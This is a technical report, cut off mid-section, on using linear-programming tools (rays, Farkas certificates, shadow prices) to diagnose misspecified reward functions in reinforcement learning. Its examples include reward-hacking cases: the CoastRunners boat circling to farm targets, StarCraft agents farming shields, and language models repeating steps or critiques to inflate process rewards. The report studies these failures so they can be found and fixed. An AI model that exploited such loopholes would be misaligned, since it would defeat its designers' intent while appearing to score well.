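# Diagnosing misspecified AI objectives with infeasibility, unboundedness and sensitivity analysis

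## Rewards, linear programs and the ways an objective can be wrong

In mathematical optimisation, a person specifies the quantities that can vary, the limits on them (the constraints) and a number to make as large as possible (the objective). A program called a solver then looks for the best option the constraints allow. People in operations research use this method to plan farms, factories and transport networks, and they have decades of experience with models that return a nonsensical answer or none at all. Reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, rests on the same idea. An agent (a program that acts) learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, and its developers choose the reward in the hope that a high total will mean good behaviour.

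OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

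Operations researchers understand fairly well what a linear model's objective and constraints can reveal when optimisation fails. An objective that grows without limit suggests that a constraint is missing, and a problem with no solution has constraints that conflict. When a solution looks odd, the modeller rechecks the numbers. It is less clear whether developers can diagnose the objectives of AI agents in the same way. Research on the two subjects developed separately, and no established method combines them.

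### What it means for an objective to be wrong

An objective is misspecified if the best outcome achievable under it is not what its designer wanted. An objective here can be a reward, a list of requirements or a written rulebook. Researchers distinguish the true reward, which scores what the designer cares about but which usually nobody can write down, from the proxy reward, which the agent optimises. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose.

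*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines misspecification more strictly, as any failure of the proxy to preserve the true objective's ordering of outcomes. Under that definition, a proxy that only swaps two very bad outcomes is misspecified, even if an agent at the optimum would choose neither. The looser definition suits diagnosis by solver, since a solver returns a best outcome and not a whole ranking. But it ignores the rest of the ranking, which matters when real training stops short of the optimum, as it often does.

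Objectives go wrong in at least three ways. One is a missing constraint, which allows behaviour the designer didn't think to rule out. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour, several of which involve a missing constraint. In one, agents playing StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields, which recharge over time. The agents let a unit's shields recover and then shot at them again instead of destroying the unit.

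Conflicting requirements have the opposite effect. Each looks reasonable alone, but no behaviour meets them all. For example, a delivery robot might be required to always take the shortest route and never enter a corridor that the route runs through.

Wrong weights, or other wrong numbers in the model, are harder to notice because the problem still has a solution. *Fixing Improperly Working Models* (McCarl and Spreen, 1997) gives an example of a farm model with a mistaken yield of 1,000 pounds of pork per hog, where 150 would be reasonable. Without any warning, the solver returns an optimal plan to plant all 600 acres with corn, feed the corn to 3,600 hogs and sell 3.6 million pounds of pork.

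The same failure can fit more than one of these categories. CoastRunners could be described as lacking the constraint "finish the race", or as giving too few points for finishing relative to hitting the targets. Both descriptions fit, but the first suggests adding a constraint and the second suggests changing the scoring.

### From a policy to a linear program

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule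 for choosing actions in each state. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.95$ a point ten steps away counts as about 0.6 of a point now. The agent's return is the sum of these discounted rewards, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected return.

Searching over policies directly is awkward, because the return depends on $\pi$ in a tangled, nonlinear way. A change of variables gets rid of the difficulty. Let

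$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

be the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The collection of these numbers is the policy's occupancy measure. Every time the agent takes $a$ in $s$ it collects $r(s,a)$, so the expected return is simply $\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)$, which is linear in $x$. The numbers are counts, so none of them is negative.

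What remains is to rule out counts that no policy could produce, and some bookkeeping at each state does this. Every visit to a state ends in exactly one action, so the flow out of state $s'$ is $\sum_a x(s',a)$. A visit begins in one of two ways. Either the process starts there, or it arrives from a state it occupied one step earlier, at the price of one more factor of $\gamma$. Flow out must equal flow in, which is also how *SPOT* (2025), a paper on policies in the form of decision trees, explains the constraint:

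$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s'.$$

Maximising the reward subject to these equations and $x \ge 0$ is a linear program (LP), a problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Manne (1960) and d'Epenoux (1963) with treating such decision problems as LPs.

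As long as $\gamma < 1$, the translation loses nothing that matters. From any feasible $x$ one recovers a policy by division, $\pi(a \mid s) = x(s,a) / \sum_{a'} x(s,a')$, and in states that the agent never reaches any choice will do. Karwowski and colleagues show that the feasible set is a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, and that it is the convex hull of the points belonging to deterministic policies (those that never randomise). A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. (Conventions differ a little. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, multiply every count by $1-\gamma$ so that the counts add up to one.)

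Each requirement adds a row to the linear program. A limit $b$ on the expected total of some cost $c(s,a)$, such as fuel or collisions, becomes $\sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le b$, and an MDP with such limits is called a constrained MDP. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the general form, with one row and one multiplier for each requirement. Without these rows, a discounted occupancy program is always feasible, because every policy supplies a feasible point, so any infeasibility must come from the requirements.

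### An invented boat race

CoastRunners has far too many states for anyone to write out its linear program. The race below is invented, modelled loosely on CoastRunners and small enough to solve by hand. The boat makes a choice in two states, the start and the lagoon, and the race ends at the finish.

| State | Action | Leads to | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | race | finish | 10 |
| start | detour | lagoon | 0 |
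| lagoon | circle | lagoon | 1 |
| lagoon | leave | finish | 10 |

The program has four variables, one per action, and two balance equations, one per state:

$$\max\ 10\,x_{\text{race}} + 0\,x_{\text{detour}} + 1\,x_{\text{circle}} + 10\,x_{\text{leave}}$$

$$\text{start:}\quad x_{\text{race}} + x_{\text{detour}} = 1$$

$$\text{lagoon:}\quad x_{\text{circle}} + x_{\text{leave}} = \gamma\,(x_{\text{detour}} + x_{\text{circle}})$$

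with all four variables non-negative. Four variables less two equations leaves a flat, two-dimensional feasible set, and for $\gamma$ below 1 it is a triangle. Take $\gamma = 0.95$. One corner is the boat that races straight to the finish, which earns 10. Another is the boat that detours and leaves at once; its ten points arrive a step late and are worth 9.5. At the last corner the boat detours and circles for ever, with $x_{\text{circle}} = 0.95/0.05 = 19$, so it earns 19. The optimum is to circle for ever. The solver has done its job correctly, and the boat never finishes.

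Setting $\gamma = 1$ removes the discount. In the lagoon's equation, $x_{\text{circle}}$ then cancels from both sides, leaving $x_{\text{leave}} = x_{\text{detour}}$. The constraints no longer limit circling, and each circle still earns a point, so the program is unbounded. For any score, some policy achieves a higher one by circling longer before it leaves. In the picture of the triangle, the circling corner is at $x_{\text{circle}} = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which goes to infinity as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

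At the same point, counts no longer always correspond to policies. The values $x_{\text{race}} = 1$ and $x_{\text{circle}} = 5$ satisfy both equations, although they describe circles in a lagoon that the boat never enters. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) sets up an undiscounted occupancy program for trees of language-model agents. It avoids the problem by assuming "uniform subcriticality", which keeps the expected counts finite under every policy. The boat race violates any such condition because circling always returns the boat to the lagoon.

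The reward is in the objective of this program, and the environment is in the balance equations. Both are needed to make the score unbounded. If the lagoon's target stayed down after one hit, the same point values would do little harm. Dharna and colleagues draw the same lesson from CoastRunners. They argue that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out differently or there had been no lagoon, so the reward function should be studied together with its environment. DeepMind (2020) places more of the blame on the reward. The points for targets were a shaping reward, which is extra reward given along the way to make learning easier, and shaping can change the optimal policy unless it is "potential-based". Roughly, potential-based shaping rewards the change in some measure of progress, so a boat that returns to where it started earns no net shaping reward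 for the trip (with a small correction when there is a discount).

### Duality

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, which uses the same numbers and has one variable for each constraint of the original, or primal, program. These variables go by the name of multipliers. The occupancy program has one balance equation per state, so its dual has one multiplier $V(s)$ per state:

$$\min_V \sum_s \mu(s) V(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V(s') \ \text{ for all } s, a.$$

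One can read $V(s)$ as a ceiling on what the agent can earn from state $s$ onward. The inequality requires each ceiling to be high enough to cover any action's immediate reward plus the discounted ceiling at the next state. (Which program gets the name "primal" is a matter of taste. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* starts from the ceilings and reaches the occupancies as the dual.)

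To see why any feasible $V$ caps the return, multiply each inequality by $x(s,a)$, which is not negative, and add them all up. This gives

$$\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le \sum_{s} V(s) \Big[ \sum_a x(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'',a} P(s \mid s'',a)\, x(s'',a) \Big] = \sum_s \mu(s) V(s),$$

where the last step uses the balance equations. So every feasible dual value is at least as large as every feasible primal value. This is weak duality. Strong duality adds that, if the primal has an optimum, the dual has one too and the two values coincide.

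In the boat race with $\gamma = 0.95$, the circling action requires $V_{\text{lagoon}} \ge 1 + 0.95\,V_{\text{lagoon}}$, so $V_{\text{lagoon}} \ge 20$. The detour then requires $V_{\text{start}} \ge 0.95 \times 20 = 19$, while racing requires only $V_{\text{start}} \ge 10$. The smallest feasible $V_{\text{start}}$ is therefore 19, the same number as before. With $\gamma = 1$, the circling action requires $V_{\text{lagoon}} \ge 1 + V_{\text{lagoon}}$. No number satisfies this, so the dual is infeasible at the same $\gamma$ that makes the primal unbounded.

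### Farkas' lemma

That coincidence is an instance of a general fact, and the tool for proving it is a result of the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas. Write the constraints of a linear program as $Ax = b$ with $x \ge 0$. Farkas' lemma states that exactly one of the following is true:

- some $x \ge 0$ satisfies $Ax = b$;
- some $y$ satisfies $A^\top y \le 0$ and $b^\top y > 0$.

Either the constraints have a solution, or one can multiply them by numbers $y$, called a Farkas certificate, and add them up to reach an evident contradiction. Andersen (2013), in *How to use Farkas’ lemma to say something important*, shows in a few lines why these cannot both be true. If $x$ and $y$ both existed, $y^\top A x$ would be at most zero, because $A^\top y \le 0$ and $x \ge 0$, but it would also equal $y^\top b$, which is positive, because $Ax = b$. It is harder to prove that a certificate exists whenever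 a solution does not, and the proof is geometric. If $b$ lies outside the cone of all vectors $Ax$ with $x \ge 0$, a flat surface separates $b$ from the cone, and $y$ is a vector perpendicular to that surface.

The same idea works for constraints that include inequalities, with sign restrictions on the multipliers. Andersen's smallest example is the pair $x \le 1$ and $x \ge 2$, which multipliers of $-1$ and $1$ combine into $0 \ge 1$. The certificate also shows how much a constraint must be relaxed to remove the contradiction. Lowering the 2 to 1.5 leaves $0 \ge 0.5$, which is still false, and the contradiction disappears only once the bound reaches 1. A constraint whose multiplier is zero plays no part in the contradiction that the certificate proves.

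In the boat example, suppose the organisers require at least half of all runs to go straight to the finish, $x_{\text{race}} \ge 0.5$, and at least 60 percent to visit the lagoon, $x_{\text{detour}} \ge 0.6$. Adding the two requirements and subtracting the start's balance equation gives the contradiction $0 \ge 0.1$. The lagoon's equation has multiplier zero, so it does not contribute to the conflict.

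For a primal that maximises $c^\top x$, the dual minimises $b^\top v$ subject to $A^\top v \ge c$. If $y$ is a Farkas certificate, then $d = -y$ satisfies $A^\top d \ge 0$ and $b^\top d < 0$. Adding a positive multiple of $d$ to a feasible $v$ therefore keeps it feasible and lowers the dual value, which falls without limit as the multiple grows. Such a direction is called a ray. A ray of the dual proves the primal infeasible because every dual value is an upper bound on the primal objective, and no feasible $x$ can satisfy upper bounds that fall without limit.

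The reverse follows from the same algebra. A ray of the primal is a direction $d \ge 0$ with $Ad = 0$ and $c^\top d > 0$, so one can move along it forever while the objective keeps rising. In the undiscounted boat race, the ray is one more circle of the lagoon. If some $v$ were feasible for the dual, then $v^\top A d \ge c^\top d > 0$. But $Ad = 0$ makes the left side zero, so no feasible $v$ exists.

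JuMP's *Infeasibility certificates*, part of the documentation of an optimisation package, explains that a problem is unbounded only if its dual is infeasible and it has at least one feasible point. Most solvers stop once they have found the ray, before looking for a feasible point, so JuMP's status code for this case is "dual infeasible" rather than "unbounded". The distinction matters for agents with requirements, because adding the organisers' two conflicting demands to the undiscounted race produces a program with a ray but no feasible point.

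### From the solver's outcome to a suspected error

Barring numerical problems, a solver finds that a linear program is unbounded, is infeasible or has an optimal solution. Unboundedness typically comes from missing constraints or wrong signs on coefficients, according to FICO's *Unboundedness*, a solver manual page. GAMS's newsletter *Dealing with Models that are Unbounded* (2020) adds another cause, a payoff that should shrink with repetition but doesn't. This cause seems to fit respawning targets, though the newsletter doesn't discuss agents and the application to them is an analogy. Infeasibility in most situations indicates an error in the formulation, according to O'Reilly's *Interpreting and using the solution of a linear programming model*. For an optimum that looks wrong, McCarl and Spreen list omitted constraints or variables, badly estimated coefficients, algebraic errors and misplaced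 numbers as possible causes.

The table lists each condition with its most likely error and the tool to use. An irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS) is a set of constraints that cannot all hold at once, though removing any one of them lets the rest hold. A shadow price is the change in the best objective value per unit of loosening in a constraint.

| Solver outcome | Suspected error | Tool |
|---|---|---|
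| Unbounded | missing constraint, wrong sign, or a payoff that should diminish | ray certificate |
| Infeasible | conflicting requirements, or a wrong number in one of them | Farkas certificate, IIS |
| Solved but strange | wrong weights, or a missing constraint that a discount or time limit hides | shadow prices, sensitivity analysis |

The last row is important for AI because reinforcement learning usually runs with a discount or a time limit, and either one makes an otherwise unbounded score finite, though still large. The boat race has the same loophole at $\gamma = 0.95$ as at $\gamma = 1$, but the solver reports an unbounded objective only at $\gamma = 1$.

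Each entry suggests a possible fault in the model, but confirming it requires knowing what the designer wanted, which the model does not contain. McCarl and Spreen describe a production plan that requires 10,000 units when the labour constraint permits fewer. The requirement may be too high, the labour supply too low, the labour needed per unit overestimated, or each unit's contribution to the target understated. The solver's output is compatible with all four explanations, and only someone who knows the factory can tell which is right. A strange optimum is also not necessarily a mistake. When AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, Go players thought the operator might have made an error, David Silver of DeepMind recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues. The move helped win the game. Similarly, a boat that circles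 a lagoon indefinitely would be behaving as intended if its designer wanted it to patrol a harbour.

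## Finding a missing constraint from an unbounded reward

To look for a missing constraint, a modeller removes whatever keeps the agent's score finite and checks whether the score then grows without limit. For an MDP, this means setting $\gamma = 1$, dropping any time limit and solving the occupancy program again. The time limit must be dropped because it gives the program a separate copy of each state for every time step. The agent only moves forward through these copies, so the program contains no loops.

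If the program has a ray, it is a set of numbers $d(s,a) \ge 0$ with

$$\sum_a d(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, d(s,a) \ \text{ for every state } s', \qquad \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d(s,a) > 0.$$

These are the balance equations without the starting distribution. No flow enters at the start or leaves at the finish, so it can only circulate. When actions are deterministic, the ray is a loop of actions or a sum of several loops, and the inequality means that the total reward from going round is positive.

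Guillot and Stauffer (2017), in *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, call such a flow a "transition cycle". They minimise costs, so the cycles that cause unboundedness in their version have negative cost, and they show that a linear program can check for one in polynomial time. They prove that any feasible solution of the undiscounted program splits into a mixture of deterministic policies that reach the finish, plus a transition cycle. There are finitely many such policies, so the mixture's reward is bounded, and only a cycle with positive reward can make the total unbounded.

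One can also search for the cycle directly by maximising $\sum r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$ with the numbers $d(s,a)$ required to add up to one. This requirement rules out no cycles, because any positive multiple of a ray is a ray. If the maximum is positive, there is a ray, and the maximum equals the best average reward per step. In the boat race, the start's equation becomes $d_{\text{race}} + d_{\text{detour}} = 0$, so both are zero. The lagoon's equation then makes $d_{\text{leave}}$ zero too. Only $d_{\text{circle}}$ can be positive, so the ray is "circle" alone, worth 1 point per lap.

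### Checking that the agent can get there

The starting distribution does not appear in the ray's equations, so the ray does not depend on where the boats start. If the organisers closed the detour, no boat could enter the lagoon, but the ray would remain and the solver would still report that the program is unbounded.

The modeller therefore needs to check which states are reachable by searching outward from the start states through every possible outcome of each action. The simplest approach is to delete unreachable states before solving. The search should use the map of possible moves, not the counts in the solver's answer, because a solver may return a point where $x_{\text{detour}} = 0$ alongside the circling ray even when the detour is open. Someone who looked only at the counts would then wrongly dismiss the ray.

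When outcomes are random, a loop can gain points on average even if some laps lose them. *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2018) shows that, within a set of connected states where an agent can stay forever, the agent can drive its total reward to infinity with probability 1 exactly when its best long-run average reward per step is positive.

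They also describe a case that the ray test misses. If the best average reward is exactly zero, the loop can behave like a fair bet, with a running total that swings arbitrarily far up and down. In their example, an agent that leaves the loop only after its total passes a target will reach that target with probability one, however high it is. The agent must remember its running total, whereas the policies in the occupancy program depend only on the current state. The program has no ray here because a lap earns nothing on average.

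### Choosing the constraint that should have blocked the loop

After finding a reachable ray, the designer has to decide what should have blocked it. A new constraint $\sum c(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le b$ blocks the ray only if $\sum c(s,a)\,d(s,a) > 0$, meaning that each lap uses up some of the allowance $b$, as it would under a limit on fuel or on laps.

Requiring the boat to finish the race does not bound the reward. At $\gamma = 1$, adding the two balance equations gives $x_{\text{race}} + x_{\text{leave}} = 1$, so every feasible solution already finishes the race exactly once. A boat can circle a million times, then leave and finish. In the finishing requirement, $x_{\text{circle}}$ has a coefficient of zero, so the requirement cannot limit it.

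Blocking the ray may also leave the behaviour wrong. With a limit of three laps on average, the best score is 13 (ten points for finishing and three for laps), so the boat still visits the lagoon. A one-point penalty per lap would instead cancel the gain from circling, and with any discount at all the boat would race straight to the finish. The right repair depends on why the designer objects to the lap, which might be because it takes time or because the same target gives points twice. Since a solver usually returns a single ray, the modeller should solve the program again after each repair to check for another loop.

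### Discounts and time limits that hide the ray

Circling forever earns $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in the discounted race, which exceeds the 10 points for racing when $\gamma > 10/11$, or about 0.909. At $\gamma = 0.9$ circling is worth 9, so the optimal boat races to the finish as its designer hoped. At $\gamma = 0.99$ circling is worth 99, so the optimal boat circles. The reward has the same point values, and therefore the same mistake, in both cases.

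A time limit has a similar effect. With $T$ steps and no discount, a boat can detour, circle $T-2$ times and leave, earning $T + 8$ points in total. That beats racing when $T$ is at least 3, and the advantage grows by one point with each extra step. A developer who tests with very short episodes and later lengthens them could see the behaviour change even though the reward is the same.

Two tests help when the problem has to stay bounded. One is to raise $\gamma$ towards 1 and check whether the best return grows like $1/(1-\gamma)$. In the boat race it is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 99 at 0.99 and 999 at 0.999. Without the lagoon it would stay at 10. Multiplying the return by $1-\gamma$ makes the pattern easier to see, because the product approaches the best average reward per step that the agent can sustain, which is 1 with the lagoon and 0 without it. By Baier and colleagues' result, a positive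 average also lets the undiscounted total grow without limit.

The growth test needs only returns, so a developer could in principle extend the method to a trained agent without writing out a linear program. If training fails to find the loop, the returns stay flat and the test misses it. Returns also grow this way when nothing is wrong if the task is meant to go on forever, such as patrolling a harbour.

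The other test is to put a large artificial upper bound on every variable and see which ones reach it. With $\gamma = 1$ and a bound of one million on each count, the best score in the boat race is 1,000,010. The circling count reaches its bound, while the others are at most 1. In a longer loop, an action that occurs twice per lap reaches the bound first and the rest stop at half a million, so any absurdly large value is worth checking. The advantage over a ray certificate is that one solution can reveal several separate loops.

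### CoastRunners and reward loops in language models

The CoastRunners boat is the best-known case. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent scored more by circling in a lagoon than it could have by completing the course normally.

In this report's terms, a lap of that lagoon is roughly a reachable cycle with positive reward, as long as the state records when each target will reappear. This is an after-the-fact interpretation, since OpenAI describes an agent that learned by trial and error and doesn't mention a linear program. OpenAI proposed learning from demonstrations as one remedy. Most people would try to finish the course, so an agent that imitated them would too.

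Similar loops appear when developers train language models with a process reward, which scores intermediate steps as well as the final answer. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) warns that a model can collect an excessively high return by repeating unnecessary reasoning steps. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to critique answers began repeating identical critiques late in training. Its responses became very long and its process reward rose, while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell. The researchers then changed the scoring prompt to require a check for repeated arguments first.

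If the state is all the text so far, each repetition produces a new state, so an exact linear program would contain no cycle. An analyst would have to treat texts that differ only in the number of repetitions as the same state, or check whether the reward keeps growing as the response gets longer.

### Potential-based shaping

Many reward loops come from shaping rewards. The potential-based kind, which dates from 1999, does not create them. Let $\Phi(s)$, the potential, be any measure of how promising a state is, and pay the agent

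$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and that no other form can guarantee this without further knowledge of the environment, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, recount.

The proof is a cancellation. Over a path $s_0, \ldots, s_T$, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

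$$F(s_0,s_1) + \gamma\,F(s_1,s_2) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} F(s_{T-1},s_T) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

A loop of $L$ steps ends in the state where it began, so the sum is $(\gamma^L - 1)\,\Phi(s_0)$. This is zero when $\gamma = 1$ and close to zero when the loop is short and $\gamma$ is close to 1.

The occupancy program gives the same result. If we set the potential to zero at the finish, multiply each state's balance equation by $\Phi(s)$ and add the equations, the shaping bonus contributes $-\sum_s \mu(s)\,\Phi(s)$ to the expected return of every policy. This is a constant, so it cannot change which policy is best. A ray's equations contain no $\mu$, so the bonus adds nothing to a ray.

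Potential-based shaping therefore neither creates nor removes a ray. In the boat race, no choice of $\Phi$ changes the one point earned per lap. To fix the reward, the designer would have to replace the target points with a potential-based bonus instead of adding the bonus to them.

The converse also holds in a simple setting. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on agents that work from images, considers rewards $F(\varphi,\psi)$ for moving from one progress score to another on a scale from 0 to 1. It proves that the rewards around every loop sum to zero if and only if $F(\varphi,\psi) = h(\psi) - h(\varphi)$ for some function $h$. To derive the formula from the loop condition, let $h(x) = F(0,x)$. The rewards for going from 0 to $x$ and back must sum to zero, so $F(x,0) = -h(x)$. The rewards around the loop from 0 to $\varphi$ to $\psi$ to 0 must also sum to zero, which gives the formula. A reward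 equal to the current progress score at every step fails the condition, because an agent can stay at a high score and keep collecting reward.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a bonus that breaks the rule. Their agents navigated small grid mazes and earned points for getting closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. A round trip between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating it forever earns a total bonus of about 2.0, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

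Potential-based shaping did not always help in their experiments either. Some agents with a narrow field of view got stuck in loops even though the theorem applied, because leaving the optimal policy unchanged does not ensure that an agent will learn it.

Their analysis also implies that, for the ray test, the program and the shaping formula must use the same $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a potential of $-1$, an agent that stands still receives a shaping reward of $0.99 \times (-1) + 1 = 0.01$ at each step. These rewards are harmless in the discounted total, but without a discount they add up forever. A modeller who sets $\gamma = 1$ in the program but leaves 0.99 in the shaping formula will find a ray for standing still that has nothing to do with the original reward.

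The potential must also stay fixed. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), the classical guarantee covers fixed potentials, but many current systems revise their guidance during training. If the potential changes partway round a loop, the terms may no longer cancel.

The same cancellation works for language models. *On Designing Effective RL Reward* proposes using the difference between the process rewards of adjacent steps as the reward. The total then depends only on the first step's process reward and the correctness of the answer, so repetition does not increase it.

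### A bounded reward can still be wrong

A reachable ray shows that the objective needs repair. Without a discount, no policy is best, and an agent that can circle for ever could incur any finite penalty and more than make up for it with later reward. Even for the harbour patrol, which is meant to circle, the designer needs to replace the total reward with something finite, such as the average reward per step.

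A bounded optimum does not show that the objective is sound. Suppose the lagoon's targets never reappear, but the first visit gives a single bonus of 5 points. There is no ray, but the best boat still detours to collect the bonus. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions written by language models, similarly distinguishes a repeated per-step bonus, which can favour delaying the end of a task, from a one-time bonus, which does not accumulate but can still change which behaviour the agent prefers.

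*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of how a proxy can go wrong by omitting things people care about. The world has $L$ such attributes, and true utility $U$ rises with each of them. A feasibility constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits what is possible, and $C$ also rises with every attribute, so the attributes compete for the same resources. Each attribute has a lower bound. The robot maximises a proxy that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes and rises with each of those.

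Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation converges to a state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and score higher.

Being at the floor need not be a disaster, so the second theorem gives the condition for unlimited loss. For every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ must be compact. Loosely, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or worse than $u$. Optimising any such proxy then eventually brings true utility down to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This guarantee fails without the compactness condition. Diminishing returns can satisfy the condition if the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks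 towards zero as an attribute grows, and $U$ and $C$ meet some technical requirements.

The paper's example is a content recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state sets each to 5, for a total utility of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and the minimum allowed value of each attribute is zero, optimizing the proxy raises those two to about 7.07 each and reduces diversity and well-being to zero. Total utility is then about 14.1.

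Much like the discount in the boat race, the floors in this model make the optimum finite but don't make it good. Without them, a linear resource constraint would allow a ray that lowers an omitted attribute to raise a counted one. This suggests checking bounded problems by listing the variables at their floors in the optimal solution and asking whether anyone cares about them. The check works only for attributes that the model includes.

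The assumption that all attributes compete is strong. If a safer boat is also faster, for example, maximising speed could improve safety. When attributes do compete, the repair is again to add a missing constraint. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot must hold every omitted attribute constant, and the proxy equals true utility with those attributes fixed, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. They acknowledge that this constraint is hard to enforce when the set of omitted attributes is large and unknown.

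### Inferring the constraint from demonstrations

When designers cannot say which constraint is missing, the behaviour of people who already do the task well may suggest one. If a skilled person could have earned more reward another way but did not, a constraint may have ruled that way out.

In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) use this idea, which they credit to earlier work by Chou and colleagues, to rank possible constraints. They assume that the reward is known and that a demonstrator follows a path $\xi$ with probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, where $R(\xi)$ is the path's total reward. Banning a state or action removes some paths and makes the remaining ones more likely. The best ban removes as much probability as possible without removing any demonstrated path. Their algorithm adds bans one at a time and stops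 when the fit barely improves. Without a stopping rule or a restricted list of candidates, it would ban every state and action that doesn't appear in the demonstrations.

In the boat race, the method gives a clear answer that may be too strict. Suppose every demonstrator races straight to the finish, and consider only runs that finish after at most five laps, with no discount. (Some limit is necessary because, with a reachable ray, the sum of $e^{R(\xi)}$ over all paths is infinite.) Racing scores 10 and a run with $n$ laps scores 10 plus $n$, so the model assigns a straight race a probability of only about 1 in 235. Banning circling raises this to 1 in 2. Banning the whole detour through the lagoon raises it to 1, so the method selects that ban, even if the designer would not object to a boat passing through the lagoon without circling. One demonstration of such a boat would rule out the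 stricter ban.

Scobee and Sastry also tried the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They learned the reward from walks without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the space, but it also inferred three spurious constraints. The method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so one volunteer walking through the obstacle's area could prevent the algorithm from detecting it.

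*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same likelihood, and later methods represent constraints with neural networks. Many of them need the agent to explore, which can mean breaking the constraint to learn it. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by exploring in a learned model of the environment. The method slightly alters a demonstrator's actions in the model, keeps the variations that earn more reward, and trains a network to classify them as forbidden.

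A lemma supports the last step. If the demonstrator is optimal among behaviours that respect the constraint, any behaviour that earns more reward must break it. The comparison has to include future reward, since a short-term gain could reduce what can be earned later. In four simulated mazes, the forbidden regions the method inferred had an average overlap score of 0.71 out of 1 with the true ones, compared with 0.43 for the main earlier method that also learns from fixed data. In five simulated robot tasks, it reduced constraint violations by 35 to 97 percent relative to that earlier method.

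These methods are hard to use for diagnosing a misspecified objective, mainly because they take the reward as given. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, so researchers generally fix the reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) relaxes this by sorting demonstrators into groups, learning each group's preferences and inferring the constraints they all share. This helps when people have different preferences under the same constraints, but the method could still mistake a preference that everyone shares for a constraint.

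The inference can mislead, as CoastRunners shows. The agent outscored the human players, who stayed out of the lagoon. If we assume the players were optimal, we must conclude that something forbade circling there. But they may never have noticed the loop, in which case they were not optimal and the lemma does not apply. Or they may have cared more about winning the race than about points, in which case the error is in the reward.

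## Isolating conflicting requirements

Every constraint that a designer adds to close a loophole also rules out some behaviour. Once the constraints together rule out every behaviour, the solver reports that the program is infeasible. This result alone is of little use to a designer with hundreds of requirements, most of which probably don't contribute to the conflict. The usual next step is to look for an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS), a set of constraints that cannot all hold, although removing any one of them lets the rest hold.

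Operations researchers developed the methods below for planning models. The methods also work unchanged on an agent's requirements, because an occupancy program is an ordinary linear program.

### Four requirements for the boat

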